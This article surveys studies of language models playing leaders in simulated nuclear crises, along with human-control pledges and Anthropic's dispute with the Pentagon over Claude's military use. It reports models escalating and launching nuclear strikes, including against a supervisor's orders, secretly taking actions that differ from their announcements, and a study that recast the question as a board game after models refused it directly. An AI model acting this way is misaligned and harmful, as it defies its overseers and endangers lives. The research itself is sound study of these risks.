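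In the simulations, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions. GPT-4-Base, a raw version without safety training, used them in about 7 percent and once gave as its justification, "We have it! Let's use it." All five models escalated at first, even when no one had attacked. These models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models with similar results, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders.

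The results depend heavily on how people set up the model. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation before acting cut the model's average escalation score by 57 percent and ended its use of nuclear weapons. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But an official could presumably get a bolder recommendation just as easily by changing the instructions.

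In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent of games reached threats of all-out nuclear attack. Three games ended in full nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the simulation's random "accidents" raised to the maximum. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

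GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference.

A much larger study from August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues), found far less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from eight models. In the crisis questions, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. Nuclear threats were more common. The share of answers that chose either a threat or use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

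Part of the gap between 2 percent and 95 percent comes from what each study counts. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 32 decisions for two players. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³², or about 48 percent. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models and the set-up, such as opponents who strike back and a winner at the end of every game.

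The language a model reasons in can change whether it chooses a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language tested.

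That refusal illustrates a weakness of the method. A model that sacks an imaginary city to win a board game may be playing the game correctly, just as a person would. Real advisers also do not have to pick from a fixed list of options. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a small sample, the models did so in 19 percent of the crisis answers, and their alternatives usually combined options or added conditions.

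Simulated leaders may be poor substitutes for real ones too. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the models' choices. Above all, none of these games measures how a president would respond to a model's advice. He might ignore it, or ask for it only to justify what he already wanted to do. To measure this, researchers would need to give human decision-makers the same crisis with and without a model's recommendation.

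Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. In 24 percent of the crisis questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked for advice only once would not know that the next answer might have been the opposite.

### Promises about nuclear control

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month Congress passed a defence law that states, as a matter of policy, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A stricter 2023 bill, which would have denied money to any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, did not pass. By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed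 states, all but Israel and North Korea, had promised human control in some form.

The promises are easy to make because hardly anyone wants a computer to launch missiles, though Payne cites experimental research which suggests that automated nuclear threats may be more credible, as Kahn had supposed. They are also so narrow that Perimeter would arguably have satisfied them, since a crew in a bunker had to launch the command rockets. They do not stop an AI system from interpreting sensor data or drafting the options that a president sees, and in a crisis like the one Petrov faced, those steps could largely determine the outcome. Countries also cannot easily inspect each other's command software to check that the promises are being kept.

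### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American policy is looser for other weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each target.

Anthropic refused to agree to a contract that let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and argued that current models were too unreliable to choose targets without a person. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. It had a reasonable democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not a software company, and a practical one, since commanders do not want to need a supplier's permission during a war. Anthropic could answer that a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and that the law on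 autonomous weapons was too vague to rely on.

Hours before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The military kept using Claude in Maven because it depended on the model too heavily to remove it during a war. Anthropic's refusal did not prevent fast approval of ranked targets, since a person still approved them. The company's limit, like the word "solely" in European data protection law, applied only where no person took part.

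The company filed two lawsuits in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the second case. Neither ruling was final. By then, Newsmax reported, the Pentagon was considering OpenAI, xAI and Google as replacements for Claude in Maven. Google had dropped the rule against weapons work that it adopted after its employees protested in 2018.
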